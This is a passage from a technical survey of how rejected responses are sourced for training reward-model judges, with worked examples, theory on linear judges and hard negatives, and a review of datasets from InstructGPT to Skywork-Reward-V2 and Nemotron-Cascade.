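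Finally, it assumes unrestricted scores, while their judge is linear. For a linear judge they derive a separate result.

### How a linear judge weighs its pairs

A linear judge describes each response by a list of numerical features h and scores it as w · h, multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up. For a preference pair, only the difference between the two feature lists matters, d = h⁺ − h⁻. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the weights small. In its simplest form, the objective is the average of ℓ(βw · d) over all pairs, plus (λ/2)|w|², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

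λw − β E[σ(−βw · d) d] = 0,

where E is the average over training pairs. Rearranging gives Corollary 1 of Li and colleagues, who also allow for penalties that treat the features unequally:

w* = (β/λ) E[σ(−βw* · d) d].

The factor σ(−βw · d) is the probability that the judge assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.5 for a pair the judge scores equally, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap in the right direction grows. The judge's weights are therefore proportional to an average of the difference vectors, with each vector weighted by this probability. Unlike Proposition 1, this result holds for any source of pairs, including human labels.

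The objective has exactly one minimum, so with gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, neither the starting weights nor the order of the pairs affects where training ends. Showing the judge easy pairs before hard ones changes the endpoint only if it changes how much each kind counts overall. Changing the proportions changes the endpoint even if the list of possible edits stays the same.

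These guarantees don't cover AdamW, the optimizer that Li and colleagues used. AdamW rescales each weight's step according to past gradients, so it can reach a different solution.

### An example with two features

Suppose a judge uses two features, style and truth. In every training pair, the chosen response is higher than the rejected one by 3 in style and 1 in truth. Both weights start at zero, there is no penalty, β is 1, and the step size is 2.

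At the start the judge gives every pair a probability of 0.5, so the first step moves the weights by 2 × 0.5 × (3, 1), to (3, 1). The training pairs now have a score gap of 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. In the next step, the factor of 0.5 is replaced by σ(−10), which is about 0.00005, so the weights barely change.

A true but plain answer differs from a more polished false one by (−1, 1) in style and truth. The gap is −3 + 1 = −2, so the judge prefers the false answer with odds of about seven to one. Longer training would only increase this error, because every update is a multiple of (3, 1) and truth never gets more than a third of the weight that style gets. The developer doesn't see the problem because the gradient vanishes, but the cause is that no training pair matched the answers on style or made the true one less polished.

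Next, we replace half of the training pairs with hard ones, in which the two responses are equally polished and differ only in truth, a difference of (0, 1). The first step moves the weights to (1.5, 1). The table shows how the judge changes from there.

| After step | Weights (style, truth) | Error factor, easy pairs | Error factor, hard pairs | Gap on the test pair (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
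| 1 | (1.50, 1.00) | 0.0041 | 0.27 | −0.50 |
| 2 | (1.51, 1.27) | 0.0030 | 0.22 | −0.24 |
| 3 | (1.52, 1.49) | 0.0023 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| 4 | (1.53, 1.68) | 0.0019 | 0.16 | +0.15 |

After one step, the easy pairs have almost no influence. The hard pairs still have a good deal, and all of it trains the judge to favor true answers. By the fourth step, the judge ranks the test pair correctly, although no training pair contained a plain true answer and a polished false one.

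In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that if some set of weights ranks all the training pairs correctly and there is no penalty, such a process makes the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction. For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest score gap in the training data as large as possible. This happens because the error factors shrink roughly exponentially as the gap grows, so in the long run only the pairs with the smallest gaps still affect the weights.

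The maximum-margin direction for the mixed pairs is that of the shortest weight vector (a, b) that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. The easy pairs require 3a + b ≥ 1 and the hard pairs require b ≥ 1. The shortest solution is (0, 1), which gives style no weight. The hard pairs alone would give the same solution. For the easy pairs alone, the maximum-margin direction is that of (3, 1).

Arriving there takes a very long time. Soudry and colleagues show that while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, the direction typically approaches its limit only as 1/log t. This example is one of the exceptional cases that are slower still, because the easy pairs also have a gap of exactly 1 in the limit. The style weight never falls, since each step adds a little to it; truth simply outgrows it. Continuing the calculation for about 22,000 steps gives weights of roughly (1.7, 10), still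 some ten degrees from the limit. (A step size of 2 is slightly more than the theorem allows for these pairs, but after the first step the gradient changes too slowly for that to matter.)

The proportion of hard pairs doesn't affect the limit, but it has a large effect on what a developer would see during training. With one hard pair in a hundred instead of one in two, the first step gives weights of (2.97, 1), and the judge needs about 1,000 steps rather than four to rank the test pair correctly. A developer who stops when the training loss looks small would stop long before the judge gets that pair right.

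### When the noise is too far from the data

The easy pairs in the example are all the same, so it leaves no doubt about them. Real negatives vary, and a few may happen to be informative. Two papers examine why a judge can still fail to learn from a noise source that meets all the conditions for recovering the right ratio.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, attribute poor density-ratio estimates to limited samples. Their toy problem uses a model of the correct form with one unknown parameter. The data and noise both follow bell curves, with widths of one millionth and 1 respectively. They gave the classifier 10,000 samples of each and searched a grid of parameter values for the lowest loss, which ruled out poor optimization as the cause. The best value was still far from the true one. The chance that any of the 10,000 noise samples lands within one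 width of the data's peak is below 1%, so the noise sample contains practically no information about the ratio there. In the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

They call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and noise (the average of log p/q over the data) exceeded about 20. At that value, a typical real example is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as probable under the data as under the noise. Long texts reach such values easily. If the sources of the chosen and rejected responses diverge by an average of 0.1 per token (a word or piece of a word), the divergence reaches 20 for responses of 200 tokens.

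Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, found that noise far from the data can make learning very slow, even with unlimited data. They took two bell curves of width 1, one for the data and one for the noise, with centres a distance R apart, and used gradient descent to find the data's centre, starting from the noise's centre. The loss starts at 0.69 and can fall to about exp(−R²/8), which is a few millionths for R = 10. Almost all of that fall happens while the estimate is still poor. Near the right answer the loss is so flat that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with R.

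To fix this, they rescale every gradient to the same length and replace the logistic loss with an exponential one. For the families of distributions they study, this reduces the number of steps to a polynomial. It would not correct Rhodes and colleagues' estimate, which was wrong even at the minimum of the loss for that sample. It also would not help the judge trained only on pairs with the difference (3, 1), because larger steps would move it further in the wrong direction.

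Rhodes and colleagues change the comparisons instead. They build a chain of intermediate distributions between the data and the noise, train a classifier to separate each one from the next, so that every comparison is hard, and add up the log ratios. A developer of judges could copy the idea with a series of rejected responses that get gradually better. But each classifier would learn from only its own part of the series and then have to score responses from all the other parts. The researchers saw no problems from this in their experiments, though they think it needs deeper analysis.

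Neither paper shows that the noise closest to the data is always best. Gutmann and Hyvärinen call the idea that noise should be close to the data an intuition that their theory only partly supports, and they say that finding the noise that gives the smallest error is quite difficult.

### Drawing hard negatives more often

Hard negatives are rare in a random pool, so a developer may want to draw them more often than they occur. Li and colleagues cite *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2021), by Joshua Robinson and colleagues, among earlier work on designing the sampler. The usual form of hard-negative weighting multiplies each candidate's chance of selection by an exponential factor,

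q_γ(y) ∝ q(y) e^(γm(y)),

where m(y) measures how closely the candidate resembles the positive. With γ = 0 the sampler is unchanged, and with larger γ it concentrates on close matches.

Suppose the pool for the question about the Moon has 100 candidates, 98 of which are about other subjects and have a resemblance of 0. The other two have a resemblance of 1: the answer that says 27 hours, and a correct paraphrase that nobody has labeled as correct. With γ = 5, each of these two becomes 148 times as likely as an off-topic answer. The useful negative's share rises from 1% to 38%, and so does the false negative's, because the weighting depends on resemblance and the paraphrase resembles the positive as closely as the error does.

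Suppose some of the two-feature judge's pairs reject a true answer that is only slightly less polished than the chosen one, a difference of (0.5, 0). To give these pairs a gap of 1, the style weight must be at least 2. The maximum-margin direction then changes from (0, 1) to (2, 1), and the plain true answer again loses to the polished false one. If the rejected answer were much less polished, with a difference of (3, 0), the style weight would need to be only 1/3, and the plain true answer would win. False negatives therefore do the most harm when they are hardest to tell from the positive, and those are the ones the weighting selects.

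A correction is possible if the developer knows roughly what share τ of the pool is as good as the positive. Whatever quantity g one averages over the pool, including the weighted loss,

average over pool = τ × (average over good responses) + (1 − τ) × (average over bad responses).

The developer can measure the average over the pool, estimate the average over good responses from those already known to be good, and then solve for the average over true negatives. This removes the effect of false negatives on average without identifying any of them. The correction depends on τ, the share of good responses in the pool, which can vary widely between open-ended prompts. Strong weighting also makes the correction unreliable, because a few close matches then dominate the averages over the pool and the good responses.

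Even without false negatives, weighting has an effect that its purpose doesn't suggest. Put q_γ into the density ratio in place of q (with β = 1), and the ideal score becomes

log [p(y | x)/q(y | x)] − γm(y) + a constant.

If m measures whether a response is on topic, the ideal judge now gives less credit for being on topic. If all the negatives are on topic, training doesn't teach the judge to reject the answer about boiling water. The mixture has to keep some easy negatives so that the judge learns to reject such answers.

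If m is instead the judge's own current score s, the formula gives (1 + γ)s = log(p/q) + a constant, so the scores shrink but the order of the responses to a prompt stays the same. In this idealised setting, choosing negatives that the judge currently scores too highly still trains it towards the same ranking, and the only advantage is that it learns faster and from fewer samples.

### Features and the seriousness of errors

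In the two-feature example, both features were available to the judge from the start. A linear judge on a frozen language model can use only what that model already represents. If the model's features are identical for "27 days" and "27 hours", the difference vector is (0, 0) and the judge learns nothing from that pair, however hard the negative is. When developers train the whole network, the negatives also shape the features. The objective may then have many minima, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting where only one layer is trained.

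Results from full networks can therefore differ from what the simple models suggest. Fan and colleagues used continuations from elsewhere in the batch as negatives. In the model with topics and correct answers, such negatives would teach only association. But training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text raised the accuracy of one of their judges on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by up to 7.7 points overall and up to 16.1 points on the mathematical part. This doesn't contradict the theory, because many of the negatives came from the same stretch of text as the positive and so were fairly hard, the rate of correct statements in web text surely varies with the topic, and the network had learned a great deal before this training. However, the size of the gain could not have been calculated from a density ratio.

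The formulas also have no term for how much an error matters to people. Li and colleagues observe that their ideal score ranks responses by how unlike a perturbation each one looks, not by how wrong it is. Suppose a sampler changes the colour of a pill in a medical answer as often as it changes the dose. If the correct colour and the correct dose are equally common among the chosen responses, and the wrong values equally rare, the ideal judge penalises both errors equally. When β is 1, doubling the frequency of dose errors lowers the score of each by log 2, or 0.69, whether the wrong dose is harmless or fatal.

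## Training records of how rejected responses are obtained

Most developers control the mix of errors in a judge's training data, such as wrong doses and wrong colours, only indirectly, through their procedure for obtaining rejected responses. In some procedures, a person or a model compares finished responses and picks the worse one. In others, the developer arranges for one response to be worse, or assumes that it is, and nobody compares them.

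### People choosing between samples

In one early procedure, a person chose the best of several responses that a single policy had generated for the same prompt. Ziegler and colleagues used four responses, and the three that lost became the negatives in a ranking loss like that of Ma and Collins, but without the correction for the distribution the samples came from. Four samples from one model tend to be similarly fluent and share recurring patterns, so the winner differs from the others mainly in whatever made the labeler choose it.

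Labelers may prefer a response for reasons other than its quality. Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying, and their final policies mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The researchers suggest that copying is an easy way to be accurate, and that some labelers may have used it as a quick check for accuracy. If the second explanation is right, the shortcut came from the labelers, and having the same people rank other samples would not have removed it.

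Stiennon and colleagues used more sources, pairing summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baseline systems and the people who had written the original posts. The summaries in a pair could therefore also differ in who or what had written them. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose human summary had between 24 and 48 tokens, but their reward model still favoured longer summaries.

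For InstructGPT, most of the responses came from models trained to imitate labelers' demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when a user asked for something harmful, labelers were to put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A refusal could therefore be the rejected response in training and the better one in the evaluation. Each ranking also yielded more pairs than responses, so the same response appeared in several pairs. This made the reward model overfit in a single pass when the developers shuffled all the pairs together, and they solved the problem by processing all the pairs for a prompt at once.

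*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which became the negative. The other reply was treated as the chosen one, but it is only the less harmful of the two and may not handle the request well.

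### How reliable the human labels are

The reported agreement rates are hard to compare directly because two people guessing at random would agree half the time on pairs but only a quarter of the time on sets of four. The last column corrects for this by showing how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could.

| Who compared with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for guessing |
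|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, with one another | 4 | about 60% | 47% |
| Ziegler and colleagues with their labelers, summaries | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Ziegler and colleagues with their labelers, cheerful text | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, with one another | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues with their labelers | 2 | 77% | 54% |
| InstructGPT's training labelers, with one another | 2 | 72.6% | 45% |
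| InstructGPT's held-out labelers, with one another | 2 | 77.3% | 55% |
| Anthropic's researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 26% |

The researchers in the first and fourth rows agreed with one another about equally well after correction for guessing. The labelers differed more between the two projects. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback, and agreement between labelers and researchers roughly doubled on the corrected scale.

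These averages hide the difference between close and distant pairs. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest. A rough calculation turns this into an error rate. Suppose every pair has a right order, and two raters each get it wrong with probability ε, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

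agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Agreement of 80% gives an ε of 11%, and agreement of 65% gives 23%. Under these assumptions, the hardest pairs are mislabeled about twice as often as the easiest. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry judge fitted to such labels would learn a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.1 for the easy pairs and 1.2 for the hard ones. The smaller gap is appropriate if people's preferences are divided, but it is a defect if one response contains a false fact that the raters could not check.

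Some evidence suggests that annotators' ability to check facts explains part of the disagreement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, then added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of tests. The average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, and by 3.2 when they followed a detailed protocol that let them use search engines and language models and required them to have code run. With a search engine, an annotator can check whether the Moon orbits the Earth in 27 days or 27 hours, even when the two answers look alike.

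### Many models and an artificial scorer

Human comparison is slow, so developers often have a language model score responses instead. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers can make preference pairs from these scores by treating a high-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.

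Since the pool contains weak and strong models, many of the rejected responses are probably easy to tell from the chosen ones. A judge can also do well on such pairs by recognising whether a weak or strong model wrote a response, because the strong models' phrasing and formatting will be more common among the chosen responses. Training on these pairs also teaches the judge any preferences peculiar to GPT-4.

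How far a model's labels can replace a person's depends on the pair. Liu and colleagues took pairs that people had already verified and labeled them again in four ways:

| Labeling method | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

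The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, since the people who made the reference labels had used search engines and language models. Even so, models alone did worst on both kinds of pair. In a related test, having language models filter a batch of public pairs without human guidance improved the resulting reward model by only 0.1 points.

### The best and the worst of N

A developer with an automatic scorer can draw N responses from one policy and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest. *From Captions to Rewards* (2025), which introduces CAREVL, a judge of answers about images, uses this method to build new pairs for examples whose original labels seemed unreliable.

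When the chosen and rejected responses are the highest- and lowest-scored of N samples, their scores are far apart by construction. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.1 for four and 3.5 for sixteen. A larger N makes the preference label more likely to be correct, but it also makes the rejected response easier to tell apart from the chosen one.

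A larger N also widens the gap in any feature correlated with the score. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length, the chosen response is longer than the rejected one by an average of 0.34 standard deviations with two samples and 1.06 with sixteen. Real quality gaps widen in the same proportion, so a larger N doesn't tilt the data further towards length. But these pairs give a judge little training signal beyond the scorer's own mixture of quality and length, and they include few of the close pairs that might separate the two.

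### Asking for a worse answer

The remaining methods label responses by how they were made. In *RLCD* (2023), Yang, Klein and colleagues have one model answer each prompt twice, once with added words that encourage a desired quality, such as harmlessness, and once with words that encourage its opposite. The first answer is labeled as chosen and the second as rejected, without anyone reading them. Both answers come from the same model and cover the same topic, so the intended quality should be the main difference. However, the model sometimes gives a decent answer despite the negative wording, and that answer becomes a false negative. It can also exaggerate the requested fault, which gives the judge an easy cue.

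*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, uses good answers to altered instructions as rejected responses. A language model writes an instruction closely related to the original but different in meaning, then answers it well. That answer becomes the rejected response to the original instruction. For the question about the Moon, the altered instruction might be "Why does the Moon have phases?" A good answer to it is true, fluent and about the Moon, so a judge needs to notice that it answers a different question. This makes it a much harder negative than the boiling-water answer, but a judge learns just as little about truth from it.

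The judge in that work is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers sample several attempts at each pair, train the judge on those that reach the known answer, and repeat the process with the improved judge. They discard pairs the judge never gets right, which removes many false negatives but also the true negatives it cannot yet recognize. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the method raised Llama 3 70B's score from 75.4 to 88.3 without human preference labels. This gain reflects the whole procedure, including the repeated training on the judge's own reasoning, so it does not show how much the altered instructions contributed.

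*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, describes a more recent version of the idea. The developers had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt so that it went slightly off topic. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, then answered the rewritten prompt to produce the rejected response, while its weaker predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, answered the original to produce the chosen one. They considered it essential to use the stronger model for the rejected response, since otherwise the two responses would be too easy to tell apart. The two models probably write in a similar style.

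They also tried asking strong models directly for answers with subtle errors, but report that this didn't work and don't explain why. Off-topic answers are easier to produce on demand, but they can't replace negatives like the 27-hours answer.

### Taking the author as the label

Nvidia's method reverses an older one. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), which introduces a model called ALMoST, Kim, Bae and colleagues assume that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt will usually give a better answer than a smaller model with fewer. They rank the answers by this assumption instead of scoring them, and filter out doubtful pairs. One filter uses length, because they had found that the better answer was usually longer.

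Pairs in which a stronger model wrote the good answer also reward a judge for recognising that model's habits, such as length or bullet points. Adding pairs in which the stronger model wrote the bad answer, as Nvidia did, works against the resulting preference for those habits, but cancels it only if the two kinds of pair are suitably balanced for each habit. Training on the reversed pairs alone would teach the opposite preference.

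A third use of authorship makes no assumption about which model is better. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduce POLAR, a method that first trains a reward model to tell whether two texts have the same author. The steps are:

- Take the opening of a document, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long, and pick two models at random from a pool.
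- Have the first model continue the opening twice. One continuation is the reference, and the other is the positive.
- Have the second model continue the same opening once. This is the negative.
- Train the reward model to give the positive a higher score than the negative when it sees each alongside the reference.

The loss is

−log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) ),

where p is the opening, A₁ the reference, A₂ the positive and B₁ the negative. The pool consisted of 53 base models, which only continue text, 78 snapshots of another base model taken during its training, and 53 chat models. Together they produced 3.6 trillion tokens, all but about 1% of them from base models.

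In many of these comparisons, the negative is presumably better written than the positive. This does not teach a preference for bad writing, because the developer picks both models at random and each is equally likely to supply the positive or the negative. Training therefore rewards only resemblance to the reference, not any writing habit in itself.

Sampling settings affected how hard the comparisons were. Dou and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 because a low temperature, which makes a model stick to its most probable words, gave too little contrast between continuations, while a high one distorted the models' characteristic behaviour. When a model got stuck repeating itself, they shortened the repetition but left signs of it, because a tendency to loop helps identify a model.

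The second stage of training adds human judgment. People ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts, and the reward model compares the other two with the best one, which serves as the reference. The smaller POLAR model picked the response that people preferred in 66.3% of cases without this stage and 74.0% with it. Recognising who wrote a response is evidently related to recognising its quality, but is not a substitute for it.

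The pre-training helped policies more than it raised test scores. The researchers used their larger reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, whose average on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. The average reached 60.8 with a reward model that skipped the authorship stage, and 59.7 with one that also had no reference to compare with. Skipping the stage removes a great deal of training along with the authorship negatives, so these figures can't establish how much the choice of negatives contributed.

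The published examples suggest that the likely shortcut is to judge an answer by how it is written. One question asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer was a single sentence giving three. The finished model gave −1.3 to a correct answer in slightly different words, −6.5 to an answer that spelled out the word and correctly counted three, and −9.5 to an answer of two in the reference's wording. Both correct answers scored above the wrong one, but the second was closer in score to the wrong answer than to the other correct one. These cases are hand-picked, but they are consistent with a judge that still gives considerable weight to how an answer is written.

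### Comparisons that people have already made

Public websites hold many comparisons that nobody made for machine learning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues trained preference models first on Stack Exchange and Reddit votes and reverted Wikipedia edits, then on a smaller amount of data made for the purpose. They call the first stage preference model pre-training. The rejected text is an answer with fewer votes or an edit that others undid. Votes also depend on when someone posted an answer and how many people saw it, so a rejected answer may be a good one posted late.

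The data came in two forms. The ranked form records that answer A beat answer B. The binary form splits this into two comparisons: A marked "good" should beat A marked "bad", and B marked "bad" should beat B marked "good". Judges pre-trained on the binary form generally did better on later tasks. Unusually, the chosen and rejected texts in each binary comparison are identical apart from the mark, so a judge can't lower the loss by favouring long texts in general. It can still use length as a shortcut by learning that long texts tend to be marked "good".

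Recent results with such pre-training are mixed. WorldPM is a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. Nvidia's developers found that a reward model started from WorldPM did better early in training than one started from the ordinary language model WorldPM was based on, but the latter caught up. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports final RewardBench scores of 94.1 with the forum comparisons and 95.2 without them. The gap was wider on the test's difficult conversational pairs, at 86.4 against 89.7. RewardBench may miss some of the benefit, since Dou and colleagues found that the gains from their pre-training appeared mainly in the policies.

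The table compares the methods, with hardness and shortcuts inferred from how each method works because few developers measure them. It omits four methods that researchers have studied mainly in experiments: continuations of unrelated web text, edits to a single property, bugs planted in working code, and minimal revisions.

| Source of the rejected response | Who decides that it is worse | Typical hardness | Likely shortcut |
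|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same policy | People | Hard, with noisy labels | Length; labelers' rules of thumb |
| Another model in a pool | A language model | Mixed, often easy | Strong models' style; the scorer's taste |
| Worst of N samples | An automatic scorer | Easier as N grows | Whatever the scorer favours |
| Answer to a discouraging prompt | Nobody | Varies with how well the model obeys | Exaggerated faults |
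| Answer to an altered instruction | Nobody | Fairly hard on relevance, no test of truth | Words missing from the original prompt |
| Weaker model's answer | Nobody | Easy if the models differ greatly | Length and style of the stronger model |
| Another model's continuation, with a reference | Nobody | Depends on how alike the models are | Resemblance in manner |
| Answer with fewer votes, or undone edit | Website users | Mixed | Popularity and timing |

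### What recent reports disclose about filtering

Most developers mix several of these sources and then discard some of the data. Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models from Skywork AI, has one of the most detailed public records. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public collections. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses that language models wrote. They kept 26 million pairs after filtering.

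The researchers removed duplicates by looking for pairs with the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. This finds repeated pairs, but not pairs whose two responses are nearly identical to each other. They removed some of those separately, by discarding pairs when annotators couldn't decide which response was better. As an example, they mention vague questions to which both responses ask for clarification and differ only in phrasing.

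Difficulty enters their procedure in two places, with opposite effects. In the first stage, they tested the current reward model on human-verified pairs and searched the unverified pool for more examples like the ones it got wrong. If p is the probability that the model gives to the right order, the number of similar examples to retrieve is

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A misjudged pair brings in eight new ones, a pair with p = 0.6 four, and a pair with p = 0.95 only one. The search compares prompts and descriptions of what a good answer needs, and ignores the responses themselves. If the judge fails on the 27-hours answer, the search may well return other questions about astronomy, but with rejected answers that are merely clumsy.

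In the second stage, which covers most of the data, they kept every pair that the reward model already ordered correctly, with p above 0.5, and sent only the rest to language models to recheck. The boiling-water pair would be kept without a recheck. This rule saves a great deal of labeling, but it is meant to find wrong labels and does not reduce the number of easy negatives.

Liu and colleagues found many wrong labels in the public data. When they swapped chosen and rejected in pairs that their filters had marked as mistaken, people agreed with the swap in 92% of a sample, so the response originally labeled rejected was usually the better one in those pairs. Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues caution that they did not examine the discarded pairs thoroughly and that many may be neither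 wrong nor useless.

They also acknowledge that preference data don't record how the two responses differ. Late in the project they considered having language models describe the difference in each pair and labeling the most informative pairs first, but with millions of pairs this would have cost too much.

Nvidia's reward model used far less data, 82,000 pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public collections with human labels, which leaves roughly 36,000 that the developers added. HelpSteer3 originally had 40,000 pairs, each with a score from −3 to 3 for how much better one response was. The developers removed the closest human comparisons by dropping pairs with a score of 0, which meant the responses were similar in quality, but they made some of their artificial comparisons harder.

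*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that, among reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, smaller ones gave more weight to style and less to overall quality than larger ones did. A shortcut present in the pairs therefore doesn't affect every judge equally, and readers could not tell from a record of the data alone how strongly a particular judge relies on it.

The successor report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), describes a different kind of judge, a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out its assessment. The policy's training prompts come from a synthetic safety dataset, HelpSteer3, and part of a public collection of Chatbot Arena votes. The judge compares every pair of responses that the policy gives to a prompt. The developers refer to the HelpSteer3 framework and an earlier Nvidia model for how the judge was trained.

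Other developers publish less. The weights of the InternLM2 reward models are available to download, but the 2.4 million preference pairs used to train them remain private. OpenAI published InstructGPT's procedure in 2022, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits how the dataset was built and how the model was trained, citing competition and safety. Outsiders cannot learn from such a report which models wrote the rejected responses, who labeled them, how many were close to the chosen ones or what the developers filtered out.

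Even if every dataset fully documented how its rejected responses were obtained, the effect of those responses would still be unknown. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of several dozen public datasets with the same recipe and averaged its scores on seven tests. UltraFeedback gave 68.8 and HelpSteer3 68.2. OffsetBias, the dataset behind Nvidia's idea of taking bad answers from a stronger model, gave only 57.9, and a version of Anthropic's harmlessness data gave 44.8. Training on all the datasets together gave 68.9, slightly less than the best single dataset at 69.4. These scores can't be used to rank ways of obtaining negatives, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, chosen responses, labelers and size, and OffsetBias and the harmlessness data cover narrower ground than the general tests do. Measuring the effect of the rejected responses would require keeping the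 prompts and chosen responses fixed and replacing only the rejected ones.

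## Experiments that change only the negatives of a judge

Some of the first experiments of this kind used models that match images with captions. Such a model learns by picking an image's caption out of a batch of captions for other images. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, found that models trained this way could do well on ordinary matching tests while largely ignoring word order. They could barely tell "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog". A random batch rarely contains both captions, so a model can almost always pick the right one without using word order. When the researchers added captions with swapped words as negatives, their model did much better on tests of word order.

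Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that many swapped captions in existing tests were ungrammatical or absurd, so a language model could pick out the true caption without seeing the image. They had a language model write more natural wrong captions and filtered out the remaining giveaways. On the new test, training on swapped captions helped less than the older tests had suggested.

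In document retrieval, many of the unlabeled passages that rank high for a question are false negatives. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *RocketQA*, read a sample and found that about 70% were relevant. Using these high-ranking passages as negatives without filtering them produced a worse system than using random passages. They became useful once a slower, more accurate model had removed the likely false negatives.

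All three problems remain. Editing words is now a common way to make negatives, but developers have to check each new kind of edit for giveaways. *Beyond Topical Similarity* repeated the warning about unlabeled passages in 2026.

### Captions of other images

Li and colleagues compared random and edited captions as negatives for a reward model. They pass an image and a caption through Qwen3-VL, a published model whose weights they usually leave frozen. They take the model's internal features from a layer below the top, average them over the words of the caption, and train a linear judge on the average. With the 2-billion-parameter version (2B), training adjusts only 2,048 weights, so they could try many kinds of negatives. The work is a preprint, and most of its comparisons rest on one training run each.

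People wrote the chosen captions to describe web images. Most of the rejected captions are edited versions of these. Some edits change a colour, number, size or spatial word, some reorder the text and drop about 30% of its sentences, and some join the start of one caption to the end of another. A small share of the rejected captions are whole captions of other images.

In one comparison, Li and colleagues trained the whole 2B model rather than a linear judge, using only captions of other images as negatives. The model learned to reject such captions 99% of the time. On Multimodal RewardBench, where a judge chooses between two responses to a question about an image, it was right on 55.9% of the pairs. The untrained model, judging by the probability it assigned to each response, was right on 56.3%, and a model trained with edits of the correct caption as negatives was right on 58.2%.

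The paper reports that the first score is below the untrained model's. The difference is about 19 of the test's 4,711 pairs, well within sampling error, so a safer reading is that near-perfect training accuracy brought no detectable benefit.

The model trained with edited captions led by 2.3 points overall, but this lead may come entirely from the test's safety and bias pairs. The two models differed most on these pairs, where the edited-caption model scored 45.1% and the other 22.4%. Li and colleagues regard results on these pairs as an artefact of response length. The scores they publish for their other judges imply that the pairs make up about 11% of the test. If the share is the same here, the pairs account for the whole gap, and the two models did equally well on everything else. Training with edited captions made the model rely less on a harmful length shortcut, but this comparison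 gives no evidence that it taught the model more about facts.

A cleaner experiment uses generated images. The chosen response is a picture made from a prompt. The rejected one is made either from a different prompt or from the same prompt with a detail changed, using the same random seed so that the two pictures resemble each other. Judges trained with different-prompt negatives agreed with the labels of 1,000 test pairs 52.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for those trained with edited-prompt negatives. That difference is about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, which is suggestive but weak evidence that the edits are better. Always giving the more common label would score 53.2%. Training on both kinds of negatives gave 56.2%, so adding pictures from other prompts to the edits made little difference.

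### Continuations from the same web page

The gains that Fan and colleagues report seem to contradict this, since their negatives also come from other entries in the batch. They join mathematical web pages into one stream and cut it into pieces of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each piece are the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 are the chosen response. In a batch of 32, each prompt's negatives are the other 31 responses. The full budget of 11 million tokens makes only about 7,200 pieces.

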